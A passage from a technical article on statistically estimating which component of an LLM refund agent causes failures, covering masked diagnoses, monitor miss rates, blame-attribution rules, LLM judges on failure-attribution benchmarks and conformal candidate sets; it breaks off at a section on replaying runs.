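| True cause | Exact diagnosis | {P,R} | {P,R,T} | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| Retrieval | 20 | 40 | 15 | 75 |
| Tool call | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |

The audit also shows that masking makes about 27% of the planner's failures appear as {P,R}, compared with 53% of retrieval's. If symmetry held, a gap as large as the one between the audited failures and the exact diagnoses would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

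The audited fraction comes from 30 cases, and sampling error in the audit alone puts the planner's share between about 31% and 44%. For the long-run share, the interval widens to about 29% to 46% because the 200 failures are also a sample. Without the audit or symmetry, the range was 25% to 62.5% even before sampling error. If the engineers had checked only 10 failures and found the same proportions, the margin from the audit would have been about ±11 percentage points instead of ±6.

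This calculation is still valid only if the logging outages were random. If they weren't, the 40 {P,R,T} failures could belong to any of the three components, and the planner's share could be anywhere from 30% to 50% even if the audited fraction is exactly right. The engineers would then learn more by auditing some of those failures than by checking the remaining {P,R} ones. Craiu and Duchesne leave open how best to choose which failures to check.

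An audit can also expose errors in the candidate sets. If the audit traced 3 of the 30 checked failures to the tool call, the engineers would know that {P,R} sometimes excludes the true cause. They should also check a few of the supposedly exact diagnoses, because those may be wrong too. Craiu and Duchesne note that researchers have paid little attention to data in which the first diagnosis may be wrong.

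### What follow-up revealed about hard drives

Craiu and Duchesne applied their method to data from 10,000 hard drives observed for four years, of which 172 failed, each from one of three possible causes. The first diagnosis either identified the cause or left the set {1,3} or {1,2,3}, and a second examination identified the cause in some of the masked cases. Craiu's *Estimation and Model Selection for the Competing Risks Model* reports these estimates of how often each cause led to each first diagnosis.

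| First diagnosis | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | 28% | 54% | 12% |
| {1,3} | 41% | – | 45% |
| {1,2,3} | 31% | 46% | 44% |

Cause 3 was the most common cause and the hardest to identify at first. Adding up the estimated hazards over the four years gives it about 55% of the failures, compared with 31% for cause 1 and 14% for cause 2. Counting only the exact first diagnoses would have given cause 3 about 28%, the smallest share of the three.

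Craiu and Duchesne also used the follow-up results to test symmetry. They reported a test statistic of 7.34 with 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.025) and rejected symmetry. But the degrees of freedom seem to be wrong. The full model has five masking probabilities for the two masked sets, and symmetry reduces them to two, so the paper's own formula gives 3. The p-value would then be about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

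These data are therefore at best suggestive evidence against symmetry. The departures from symmetry are also modest, with no masked set more than about 1.5 times as likely after one of its members as after another. The standard errors on the {1,2,3} estimates are 6 to 12 percentage points, which is large enough to explain much of that difference.

The drives do provide strong evidence that the causes followed different patterns over time. The estimated hazard for cause 3 rose from 0.03% in the first year to 0.39% in the fourth, while cause 1 was most common in the first year. Craiu and Duchesne rejected proportional hazards with a p-value of 0.000004. The masking estimates hardly depended on how these hazards were modeled, since the 2002 study by Flehinger's team assumed a specific formula and obtained nearly the same percentages.

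### Choosing which failures to check

Follow-up gives the right answer only if the choice of cases doesn't depend on the true cause after the analysis accounts for everything used to make that choice. Craiu and Duchesne allow investigators to choose cases by candidate set or by time of failure, so the shop can check {P,R} failures more often than others. If it also checks large refunds more often than small ones, it should estimate the planner's fraction separately for each group, then average the estimates, weighting each by the number of failures in its group.

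Busy engineers may choose to check the cases that look easiest to solve. Suppose the planner caused 20 of the 60 {P,R} failures and retrieval caused 40, but planner faults are easier to recognise once someone reads the request. If the engineers check the 30 easiest cases, these might include all 20 planner faults and only 10 retrieval faults. They would then attribute two thirds of the {P,R} failures to the planner and estimate the shares as 50%, 25% and 25%.

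This wrong answer matches the symmetric estimate exactly, so the audit would seem to confirm the assumption it should have refuted. The calculated margin of error would still be about ±6 percentage points, because the formula doesn't account for how the engineers chose the cases. A milder preference that produced 15 faults of each kind would give estimates of 44% for the planner and 31% for retrieval.

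Cases chosen this way are still useful if the engineers don't generalize from those 30 failures to the rest. They can conclude that the planner caused between 20 and 50 of the 60 {P,R} failures, so its share lies between 37.5% and about 56%. Checking a random sample of the other 30 would narrow that range.

Even a random sample can become biased if some investigations fail. Suppose the engineers draw 30 cases at random and attribute 8 to the planner and 16 to retrieval, but can't resolve the other 6. Dropping those 6 gives the planner one third of the {P,R} failures, as before. But retrieval faults may be harder to prove, so all 6 could be retrieval's, though they could also all be the planner's. The planner's overall share would be 35% in the first case and 42.5% in the second, before accounting for sampling error. The engineers should report that range and should not replace the unresolved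 cases with easier ones.

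## Monitors and failures that need two faults

The shop's example has so far left out the monitor, which checks each refund before the money goes out. With the monitor in place, the shop pays a wrong refund only if the planner, retrieval or the tool call makes an error and the monitor misses it. Engineers therefore can't add the monitor to the list of possible causes as a fourth component in a series system, where any one component's failure makes the whole system fail. Even if the monitor misses every error, the shop loses nothing as long as the other three components make none.

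The monitor can cause a different failure on its own by blocking a refund the customer was owed. It therefore fits the series model for wrongly refused refunds but not for wrongly paid ones, so engineers should analyse the two outcomes separately.

### Series, parallel and coherent systems

A *parallel system* works as long as at least one of its components works. *Reliability Estimation in Coherent Systems* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo, 2018) treats series and parallel systems as special cases of a *coherent system*, in which every component matters and replacing a failed component with a working one never makes the system worse.

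The refund agent mixes the two designs. The planner, retrieval and the tool call form a series system, because an error in any of them can produce a wrong refund request. The monitor is in parallel with that group. A *minimal cut set* is a set of component failures that together make the system fail, where every failure in the set is necessary. This system has three, each pairing the monitor with one of the other components.

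Agents are not always coherent, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the planner's query leaves out the sale, so retrieval returns the 60-day rule, and the tool call fetches the date of the wrong order, placed 70 days ago. The agent refuses the refund on the 40-day-old jacket, which happens to be correct. If the engineers then repair the tool call, the agent compares 40 days with 60 and tries to issue the refund. The models below assume that repairs never turn successful runs into failures, which a team can test by checking the effects of its own repairs.

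### When the unknown is a combination

The masked-cause likelihood adds up the shares of the components that could have caused a failure. When a failure needs two faults, it adds up the shares of the possible pairs instead. Suppose the shop paid a wrong refund and the log clears the tool call but can't separate the planner from retrieval. The monitor must have missed the error, so the candidates are the pairs PM (planner and monitor) and RM (retrieval and monitor). Under the symmetry assumption, now applied to pairs, the probability of this log entry is

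Pr({PM,RM}) = m(PM,RM) × (s(PM) + s(RM))

where s(PM) is the fraction of wrong refunds that came from the planner and monitor together. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the shares mean something different. If the planner and retrieval err equally often and the monitor misses the planner's errors twice as often, PM will have twice the share of RM.

Other designs have more combinations. If three models vote on each refund and the majority decides, a wrong decision needs at least two wrong votes. Engineers call this a 2-out-of-3 system, because it works if at least two of its three components work.

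Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo describe a 2-out-of-3 machine in which component 1 fails first and the machine keeps running. Component 3 then fails at time t and stops it, while component 2 still works. If the components fail independently, the likelihood of this record is F₁(t) × f₃(t) × S₂(t). Here F₁(t) is the probability that component 1 has failed by time t, f₃(t) is the probability density of component 3 failing at that moment, and S₂(t) is the probability that component 2 is still working. If the investigators know that components 1 and 3 are down but not which failed last, they add the two possible orders:

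[F₁(t) × f₃(t) + F₃(t) × f₁(t)] × S₂(t)

If they also don't know which pair failed, they add the matching terms for the other pairs. R-universe's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for k-out-of-n System Data* (2026), the manual for a free statistics package, gives the general rule. When a system fails after k component failures, the likelihood sums over every group of k components in the candidate set. With k = 1, this is the series likelihood. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of methods for deciding which component to test next, also describes the probabilities in such systems as belonging to groups of components.

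Independence is a strong assumption for voting models, since three copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Rodrigues, Bhering and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bayesian Estimation of Component Reliability in Coherent Systems* that without independence, a coherent system's failure records do not determine how reliable each component is, a result like Tsiatis's.

In their work with the hard-drive records, Rodrigues and colleagues also simulated 300 systems of the 2-out-of-3 type. In 40% of them, the analyst knew which two components had failed but not which had failed last. Their estimates of the three components' survival probabilities were off by an average of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6 percentage points. An older method that treats all components as identical was off by 13.6, 1.8 and 13.3 points. It probably did well on the second component because that component's average lifetime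 lay between the other two.

These results are encouraging, but the method decides separately for each masked component whether that component failed last, so it can pick both members of a pair or neither. It also compares a probability density with a probability, so recording time in days instead of years would change the estimates. The shop's problem also differs from the simulated one, because the shop knows the order (the monitor always acts last) but may not know which component made the error that the monitor missed.

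### One hundred wrong refunds in 10,000 runs

Suppose the shop's agent now handles 10,000 requests and pays 100 wrong refunds. An *upstream fault* is an error by the planner, retrieval or the tool call that will lead to a wrong refund unless the monitor stops it. The monitor's *miss rate* is the fraction of runs with an upstream fault that it lets through. Then

wrong refunds = 10,000 × upstream fault rate × miss rate

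An upstream fault rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% give 100 wrong refunds, and so do an upstream fault rate of 2% and a miss rate of 50%. If u is the upstream fault rate and v the miss rate, the likelihood of the shop's record is (uv)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − uv)⁹⁹⁰⁰, which depends only on their product. The failures show that the product is about 1%, but u could be anything from 1% to 100%. A larger sample would measure the product more precisely but would not separate the two rates. Diagnosing each failure perfectly would not separate them either, because every wrong refund involves one upstream fault and one miss.

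Parallel machines pose a similar problem. R-universe's *Observation Schemes*, a tutorial for the same package, simulates 100 two-component systems that run until both components have failed. The system's lifetime gives little information about the component that usually fails first. The software estimated that component's characteristic lifetime at 0.78 from system lifetimes alone and at 2.00 with periodic checks on each component. The true value was 2. These estimates come from a single simulated sample, but the remedy also works for the shop, which needs to observe the monitor when nothing goes wrong.

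### What blocked runs add

If the monitor logs the refunds it blocks, the engineers can tell the two explanations apart. The monitor blocks 400 of the 500 runs with an upstream fault in the first explanation, and 100 of 200 in the second. Adding the blocked refunds to the wrong refunds gives the number of upstream faults, and dividing the wrong refunds by that total gives the miss rate.

The monitor also blocks some refunds that it should have let through, so the count of blocked runs isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. For example, the table shows that both can still fit a total of 495 blocked runs.

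| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream fault rate | 5% | 2% |
| Monitor's miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| Runs with an upstream fault | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds blocked | 400 | 100 |
| False alarms needed to reach 495 blocks | 95 (1% of sound runs) | 395 (4% of sound runs) |

The false-alarm rate is a third unknown, and the shop has only two counts. The engineers can settle the matter by checking a random sample of blocked runs. If they check 100 and find that 81 contained a real fault, about 400 of the 495 blocks were justified, which supports the first explanation. Under the second, they would have expected to find about 20. Sampling error in this check leaves the miss rate between about 19% and 21%.

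The calculation also assumes that the shop has found every wrong refund. If customers and auditors noticed only half of them, the true number is 200, and the miss rate is 200 out of 600, or 33%. A shop that studies only known failures and blocked runs will tend to overrate its monitor. It could correct this by checking a random sample of the refunds that the monitor approved, but the sample has to be large because only a small fraction of those refunds are wrong.

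### Why shares of blame mislead

If the first explanation is right, halving either the upstream fault rate to 2.5% or the miss rate to 10% would reduce the wrong refunds from 100 to 50. Doing both would reduce them to 25. Either a perfect monitor or perfect upstream components would prevent all 100.

When a failure needs two faults, removing either one prevents the whole failure, so the preventable shares here add up to 200%. Any split of the blame that adds up to 100% hides this. If a report attributed 70% of the harm from 100 wrong refunds to the upstream components and 30% to the monitor, a manager would reasonably expect a perfect monitor to prevent 30 of them, but it would prevent all 100. That expectation would be right for a series system with one cause per failure, where removing a cause prevents its own share of the failures (unless another fault then takes its place).

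The two repairs have different side effects. Halving the upstream faults would reduce justified blocks from 400 to 200, so staff would have fewer cases to sort out by hand. Halving the miss rate would raise justified blocks to 450, and a stricter monitor might also produce more false alarms.

Halving one rate halves the harm only if the other rate stays the same. Suppose the monitor catches all 400 of the obvious faults among the 500 upstream faults and misses all 100 of the subtle ones. If the engineers eliminate 250 obvious faults, they halve the upstream fault rate, but the shop still pays 100 wrong refunds. The miss rate has risen from 20% to 40%, though the monitor hasn't changed. Before relying on the formula, engineers should estimate the miss rate separately for each kind of fault.

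### Blaming the monitor or the originator

Benchmark designers who attribute each failure to only one component have to choose between the one that made the error and the one that missed it. In their benchmark TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues choose the later component if its explicit job was to catch the error. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have detected it, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error.

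Their formal definition can give a different answer. It selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose the shop's monitor never notices when a query leaves out the sale. The run is then certain to fail as soon as the planner writes such a query, so the planner is at fault under the formal definition, while the monitor is at fault under the rule about responsibilities. For the same reason, a monitor that catches no errors would not be at fault under the formal definition.

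Zhang and colleagues instead blame the earliest decisive error. Correcting either the planner's query or the monitor's miss would have prevented the refund, so both errors are decisive, but the planner's came first. A monitor always acts after the error it should catch, so its miss never gets the blame under this rule. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same convention, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly looks for the step that introduced the failure.

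Some rules fall between these. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) mark the earliest error that established the failure, but if a sound tool call returned bad evidence, they mark the first step that misread or misused it. In the earlier example of the outdated returns page, this would move the blame from retrieval to the planner. *DeFA* (2026) asks a language model which of the qualifying errors explains the failure most directly, and that need not be the earliest. *VerifyMAS* (2026) can blame several agents, but excludes those that merely followed a faulty agent's instructions.

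To see how much the choice matters, suppose 50 of the shop's 100 wrong refunds began with the planner, 25 with retrieval and 25 with the tool call. The monitor's instructions require it to check refunds against the returns policy but don't mention order dates, so it was responsible for catching the 75 errors that began with the planner or retrieval, but not the 25 that began with the tool call.

| Rule | Planner | Retrieval | Tool call | Monitor | Total |
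|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the originator | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Blame the monitor for errors it should have caught | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Name everyone who contributed | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 175 |

If a manager later decides that the monitor should also have checked dates, the second rule assigns all 100 failures to the monitor, even though the runs have not changed.

Blaming the originator helps engineers choose which upstream component to repair, but it hides any decline in the monitor's performance. If the miss rate rose from 20% to 40%, the shop would pay 200 wrong refunds and attribute all of them to the planner, retrieval and the tool call. Blaming the monitor shows an auditor whether the safeguard did its job, but a decline in the upstream components would then look like a decline in the monitor. If the upstream fault rate doubled instead, the monitor's count would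 rise from 75 to 150, even though it caught the same fraction of errors.

It is unclear how much this affects published results. Chen and colleagues found that the types of agent at fault had a similar distribution in TraceElephant and in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, despite the different rules. Perhaps few of those runs had a component explicitly assigned to catch the error. The benchmarks also contain different runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. In a better test, annotators would record the originator and any missed check separately for each run, so that researchers could apply both rules to the same failures.

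## Candidate sets produced by language-model judges

In the examples so far, engineers found each candidate set by reading a log and ruling out components. A company with thousands of failures would want to give that job to a language model, which researchers call a *judge* when it is used this way. A judge's answers can go into the same likelihood as an engineer's only if they meet the same conditions, and published tests of judges give little reason to expect that they will.

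### From an answer to a candidate set

A judge receives the log of a failed run, the user's request and an instruction to name the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the log. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and decides whether the error is there. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The log shows which component acted at each step, so naming a step also identifies a component. For example, picking the step where the agent wrote the jacket query identifies the planner.

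When a language-model judge names a single component, its answer is a candidate set with one member, so an engineer who enters it in the shop's table is treating it as an exact diagnosis. If the judge is wrong, the set leaves out the true cause. Engineers can get larger sets by asking the judge for a ranked list and keeping the top few entries, by running it several times and keeping every component it names, or by having it score each suspect and keeping those above a threshold.

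If the judge lists steps, someone still has to convert them into components. Three suspect steps that all belong to the planner give the set {P}. If they belong one each to the planner, retrieval and the tool call, the set is {P,R,T}, and the judge has not narrowed the cause.

### Accuracy on Who&When

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, which average nine steps, and Magentic-One produced the other 58, which average 29. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the labelled step.

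Commercial models from 2026 do much better with a plain prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* tested five of them on part of the benchmark. The models found the labelled step in 43 to 52% of the short logs and 25 to 39% of the long ones, and named the right agent in 57 to 82% of cases. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, which would mean the best and worst models differed by four logs.

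Reorganising the log before the judge reads it also helps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each log into a graph. Each node summarises the inputs and outputs of one or more steps. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way tied to the failure. A second model checks the graph against the log. The judge starts from a suspicious node and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

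For the jacket refund, the judge could start at the payment, trace the 60-day limit back to retrieval, and trace the incomplete query back to the planner. If the log didn't contain the query, the judge would have no evidence linking the error to the planner and would have to stop at retrieval.

As the judge, Anthropic's Opus 5 found the labelled step in 46.4% of the short logs when it read them raw. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised this to 48.8%, a simpler graph to 52.0%, and the full method to 55.2%. The full method also named the right agent 71.2% of the time. On the long logs, it found the step in 29.3% of cases, compared with 22.4% when Opus 5 read the whole raw log at once.

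The short-log results come from 125 logs, so the 55.2% score has a margin of error of about nine points. Its lead over the previous best score of 51.6% is four or five logs. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of the answers fell within three steps of the label, but a window of three steps on either side covers most of a nine-step log.

### What the judge needs to see

Some of the remaining errors arise because the Who&When logs omit what each agent read. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with TraceElephant, which contains full records of 380 runs of Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and the software-repair system SWE-agent. Of these runs, 220 failed. Experts first labelled the failures independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the component responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases.

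The researchers then removed parts of the record and asked a judge to diagnose the same failures. The judge was an agent that could search the log and look up entries as needed.

| What the judge could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No task or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's abstract reports a relative accuracy gain of up to 76%, based on a rise from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more of the 220 failures, and the judge still missed the labelled step in seven out of ten failures. For components, the gain was 12 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms.

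These results also depend on telling the judge the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy fell from 66% to 59% for the component and from 30% to 26% for the step. The shop could usually supply the answer after an audit, because it would know it should have refused the refund.

The experiment supports logging inputs before investing in a more elaborate judge. Missing inputs reduced step accuracy by 11 points, more than the nine points that influence graphs added for Opus 5 on the short Who&When logs. However, the two benchmarks contain different failures.

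### Planted errors

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers plant errors in runs that would otherwise have succeeded. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then injected an error. They collected 12,326 failures this way, from 26 sets of tasks and three kinds of media. Because they chose where each error went, they didn't have to infer the label afterwards.

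Later studies have tested judges on the benchmark's text runs, where scores are much higher than on natural failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares prompted models with a method of the same name, which trains a small network to find the decisive error from a language model's internal activations. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method found the exact step.

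| Method | Who&When Pro (planted) | Who&When, short logs | Who&When, long logs | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26% | 16% | 6% | 13% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 33% | 27% | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 64% | 32% | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| ReCast | 91% | 45% | 33% | 36% | 27% |

ReCast's 91% can't be fairly compared with its other scores, because ReCast was trained on other runs from *Who&When Pro* for that test and on a separate collection for the rest. The prompted model had no such training, yet its step-by-step score was still at least twice as high on planted errors as on any set of natural ones. Shorter logs explain some of this gap, as the results for random choice show. Planted errors are probably also easier to spot when the judge reads one step at a time, because each is a sudden departure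 from a run that was going well.

The wording of planted errors may also make them easier to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method on the words and character strings in each step, without using a language model. It found 91% of the planted errors, and still found 87% after the researchers hid the words that carried the content, so its success almost certainly didn't depend on the logic of the run.

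The same method found only 27% of the natural failures in TraceElephant when trained on other failures from that benchmark. It also transferred poorly to planted errors from agent frameworks that were not in its training data. Duan and colleagues reported that it found 49.0% of these errors, compared with 49.4% for a rule that always chose the last step.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) left *Who&When Pro* out of their benchmark, partly because the data published with it don't show which failures came from the same original run. Ten planted errors that share one beginning provide less evidence than ten independent failures. One of the researchers' own methods for planting errors changed which earlier event a step depended on, and they found that a rule that checked only for traces of this edit caught every planted error.

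The shop therefore shouldn't use a judge's accuracy on planted errors to estimate its accuracy on real refunds. Planted errors are still useful for checking whether a judge can find a particular kind of fault at all.

### Scores that a fixed rule can match

Labels on natural failures can also be guessed without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared judges with rules that don't use the log's contents, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. The comparison used runs of customer-service agents on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks. Always naming the last step was right for 88% of the failures in one airline data set and 96% in a retail one.

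The rule works because the researchers' labelling method puts most labels at or near the end of the run. They replayed each run to find the decisive step, where the agent changed the database in a way that put the customer's goal out of reach. Most failures had no such step because the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. For these, they labelled the step where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of one model's 596 failures (11%). On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance.

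A judge can therefore get a low score for reading the log sensibly. GPT-4o scored below the last-step rule on the data sets where most agents had given up, because it tended to name an early cause. The open model Mistral-Small-24B also scored below the rule, with 41% on one data set and 5% on another. When the researchers told Mistral to treat giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, but the last-step rule still did better on both. Much of Mistral's apparent failure came from a disagreement about definitions, which human annotators have too.

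Fixed rules also do surprisingly well on Who&When. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the long logs, while the best method in the original 2025 study was right for 8.8% of them by Naagarajan and Streif's count. A fixed rule can match a model's ranked list too. Duan and colleagues found that the top three steps chosen by the open model Mixtral-8x7B included the labelled step in 52% of the short logs, and that the first three steps of each log included it just as often.

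To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best fixed rule from the judge's accuracy. They choose the rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that the selection doesn't inflate its score. GPT-4o beat the rule by 14 points on the short logs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Several published systems keep a clear lead, so the best judges rely on more than a step's position in the log. One such system scored 51.6%, against 15.9% for always naming the first step.

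The same correction would help to interpret a result in *A Mechanistic Study*, which trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. The classifier often identified the labelled step when the model's own answer did not. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it was right on 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The paper concludes that the models encode more about the failure than their answers show. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where in a log the labels tend to fall.

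Positional bias distorts failure shares more than it reduces accuracy. The shop's planner acts early, so a judge that defaults to an early step when it is unsure blames the planner. Suppose the planner caused 100 of the 200 failures, and retrieval and the tool call caused 50 each. The judge recognises half of each component's faults and blames the planner for the rest. It is right about all the planner's failures and half of the others, so its accuracy is 75%, above the 71% component accuracy of influence graphs. But it attributes 150 failures to the planner, which raises the planner's share from 50% to 75%.

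Judges can be one-sided in other ways. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared nine setups for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task itself. The best setup, in which GPT-5.2 Codex could run code to check its conclusions, agreed with humans almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. The weaker models blamed the task too often and came up with plausible defences of the agent. Two judges that are both 70% accurate may therefore differ in the share of failures they attribute to each cause.

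### Sets with a coverage guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a judge's scores into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agent logs. The method needs some failures whose decisive error is already labelled, which are used to calculate how large the sets have to be.

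Suppose the shop has 99 labelled failures and wants its candidate sets to contain the labelled error 80% of the time. In one version of the method, called right filtering, the judge gives each step a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For each labelled run, the engineers add up the scores from the first step to the labelled error and divide by the number of steps in the run. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and use the 80th as the threshold. In general, with n labelled runs and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

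For a new failure, the engineers start at the first step and keep adding steps as long as the result of the same calculation stays at or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the new run has ten steps. If the scores add up to 2.7 by step 7 and 3.2 by step 8, dividing by the ten steps gives 0.27 and 0.32, so the set contains steps 1 to 7.

The guarantee requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new run's result, calculated up to its own unknown error, is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the set includes the error. Feng and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 80% and 81%.

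Coverage is still 80% with a poor judge, but the sets are usually larger. However, the 80% is an average over many samples of labelled runs. Once the shop has fixed its threshold using one sample of 99, the long-run coverage will usually be between 72% and 87%. The guarantee is also about including the step the experts labelled, so if they marked the wrong step, a set can include it and still exclude the true cause.

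On Who&When, the sets were large. Feng and colleagues set the threshold on half of the logs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. At 80% coverage, right filtering with GPT-4o-mini as the judge removed an average of 31% of each log. The four other methods removed between 12% and 21%. Even with right filtering, an investigator would still have to read about six steps of a nine-step log, or 20 of a 29-step one.

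Even the 31% may have little to do with the judge's scores. If a judge gave every step the same score, right filtering would keep the same opening fraction of every log, and that fraction would depend only on where errors tend to occur, which is early in Who&When. The researchers' experiments with planted errors in maths problems also suggest this. In those experiments, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct step 11.0% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing at 11.8%. Yet when most of the errors were near the start, right filtering with its scores removed 64% of each log for one agent system and 71% for another.

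A better judge can produce much smaller sets. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on labelled runs with planted errors, and it found the faulty step 73% of the time in the same kind of maths problem. They used its scores with the ordinary conformal method, which doesn't require the chosen steps to be next to each other. This removed about 80% of each log when the errors were near the start. Who&When has too few labelled logs to train such a judge.

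### Conformal sets and the three conditions

The sets in that study contain steps, but the shop needs sets of components. In the ten-step example, steps 1 to 7 probably include the plan, the search and the date lookup, so removing the other three steps would still leave all three components, {P,R,T}. The shop could avoid this by having the judge score the components directly and applying the ordinary conformal method to those scores. The sets would still have to meet the three conditions of the masked-cause likelihood: each set contains the true cause, masking is symmetric, and masking doesn't depend on the failure shares.

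Coverage of 80% violates the first condition by design. In about 40 of the shop's 200 failures, the set would omit the true cause, and the likelihood would rule out the component at fault. The guarantee also allows these omissions to be concentrated in one or two components. In the next table, the sets have exactly 80% coverage overall, but they include the cause for 95% of planner faults and only 60% of retrieval faults.

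| True cause | {P} | {R} | {T} | {P,R} | All failures | Cause included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 55 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 100 | 95% |
| Retrieval | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Tool call | 15 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 50 | 70% |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 80% |

The likelihood depends only on the totals in the last row. It gives the planner and retrieval a combined share of 160/200 and assigns 90/100 of that to the planner. The estimated shares are therefore 72% for the planner, 8% for retrieval and 20% for the tool call, while the true shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Symmetry holds for {P,R}, since 40% of the planner's failures and 40% of retrieval's are assigned that set, so the whole error comes from sets that exclude the true cause.

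With enough labelled failures of each kind, the shop could set a separate threshold for each component and guarantee 80% coverage for all three, but its estimate of each component's share of failures could still be wrong. Suppose that, for both the planner and retrieval, 40% of failures appear as exact diagnoses, 40% as {P,R} and 20% wrongly as {T}. The tool call's failures appear as {T} 80% of the time and wrongly as {P,R} the rest. The estimate is then 43% for the planner, 22% for retrieval and 35% for the tool call. The tool call's share is too high because the other two components together cause more failures than it does, so more failures are wrongly assigned to it than are wrongly assigned to them.

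Higher coverage reduces these errors but makes the sets larger. If a weak judge has to return {P,R,T} for nearly every failure to reach 95% coverage, its sets add almost no information to the likelihood, because a set with all three components doesn't affect the estimate.

Even sets that always contain the true cause can violate symmetry. Suppose the judge gives the planner a high score in every run, regardless of the evidence, and adds retrieval or the tool call when it detects evidence against them. Planner faults then mostly appear as {P}, retrieval faults as {P,R}, and tool-call faults as {P,T}. Under the symmetry assumption, the log is most probable if the planner caused every failure, because the planner is in every set. Maximizing the likelihood therefore attributes 100% of failures to the planner. Right filtering produces sets that start at the first step, so it would have the same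 effect on any agent whose planner acts first. Unless all the sets were {P,R,T}, the estimate would attribute failures to the planner that it didn't cause.

The third condition is easier to meet, because the shop can finalize the judge's instructions and the threshold before it looks at the new failures. The current shares then can't affect how the judge forms the sets.

A change in each component's share of failures can still invalidate the coverage guarantee, because the new failures are then no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones. Suppose the engineers in the example above prevent three quarters of the planner's failures, and the other two components fail as often as before. The planner then causes 20% of failures and the other two cause 40% each. If the judge's candidate sets still include the cause for 95% of the planner's failures and for 60% and 70% of the other two components'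 failures, overall coverage drops from 80% to 71%. The engineers would need to label new failures and recalibrate after every major repair.

Conformal sets are therefore better for helping an investigator decide how much of a log to read than for estimating each component's share of failures. To estimate shares, the shop would do better to use its 99 labelled failures to count how often faults in each component lead to each of the judge's answers, then correct the estimates for those error rates.

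## Re-running the agent to test a suspected cause

A language-model judge may attribute a wrong refund to the planner, but its answer is only a hypothesis. Engineers can test it by *replay*, which means restoring the run at the suspected step, correcting one thing and letting the agent continue. If the agent succeeds much more often with the correction than without it, the suspected step affected the outcome. An audit of masked refunds could use replay to find exact causes if the restored run is a faithful copy and the engineers compare enough continuations.

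### Restoring a run and changing one thing

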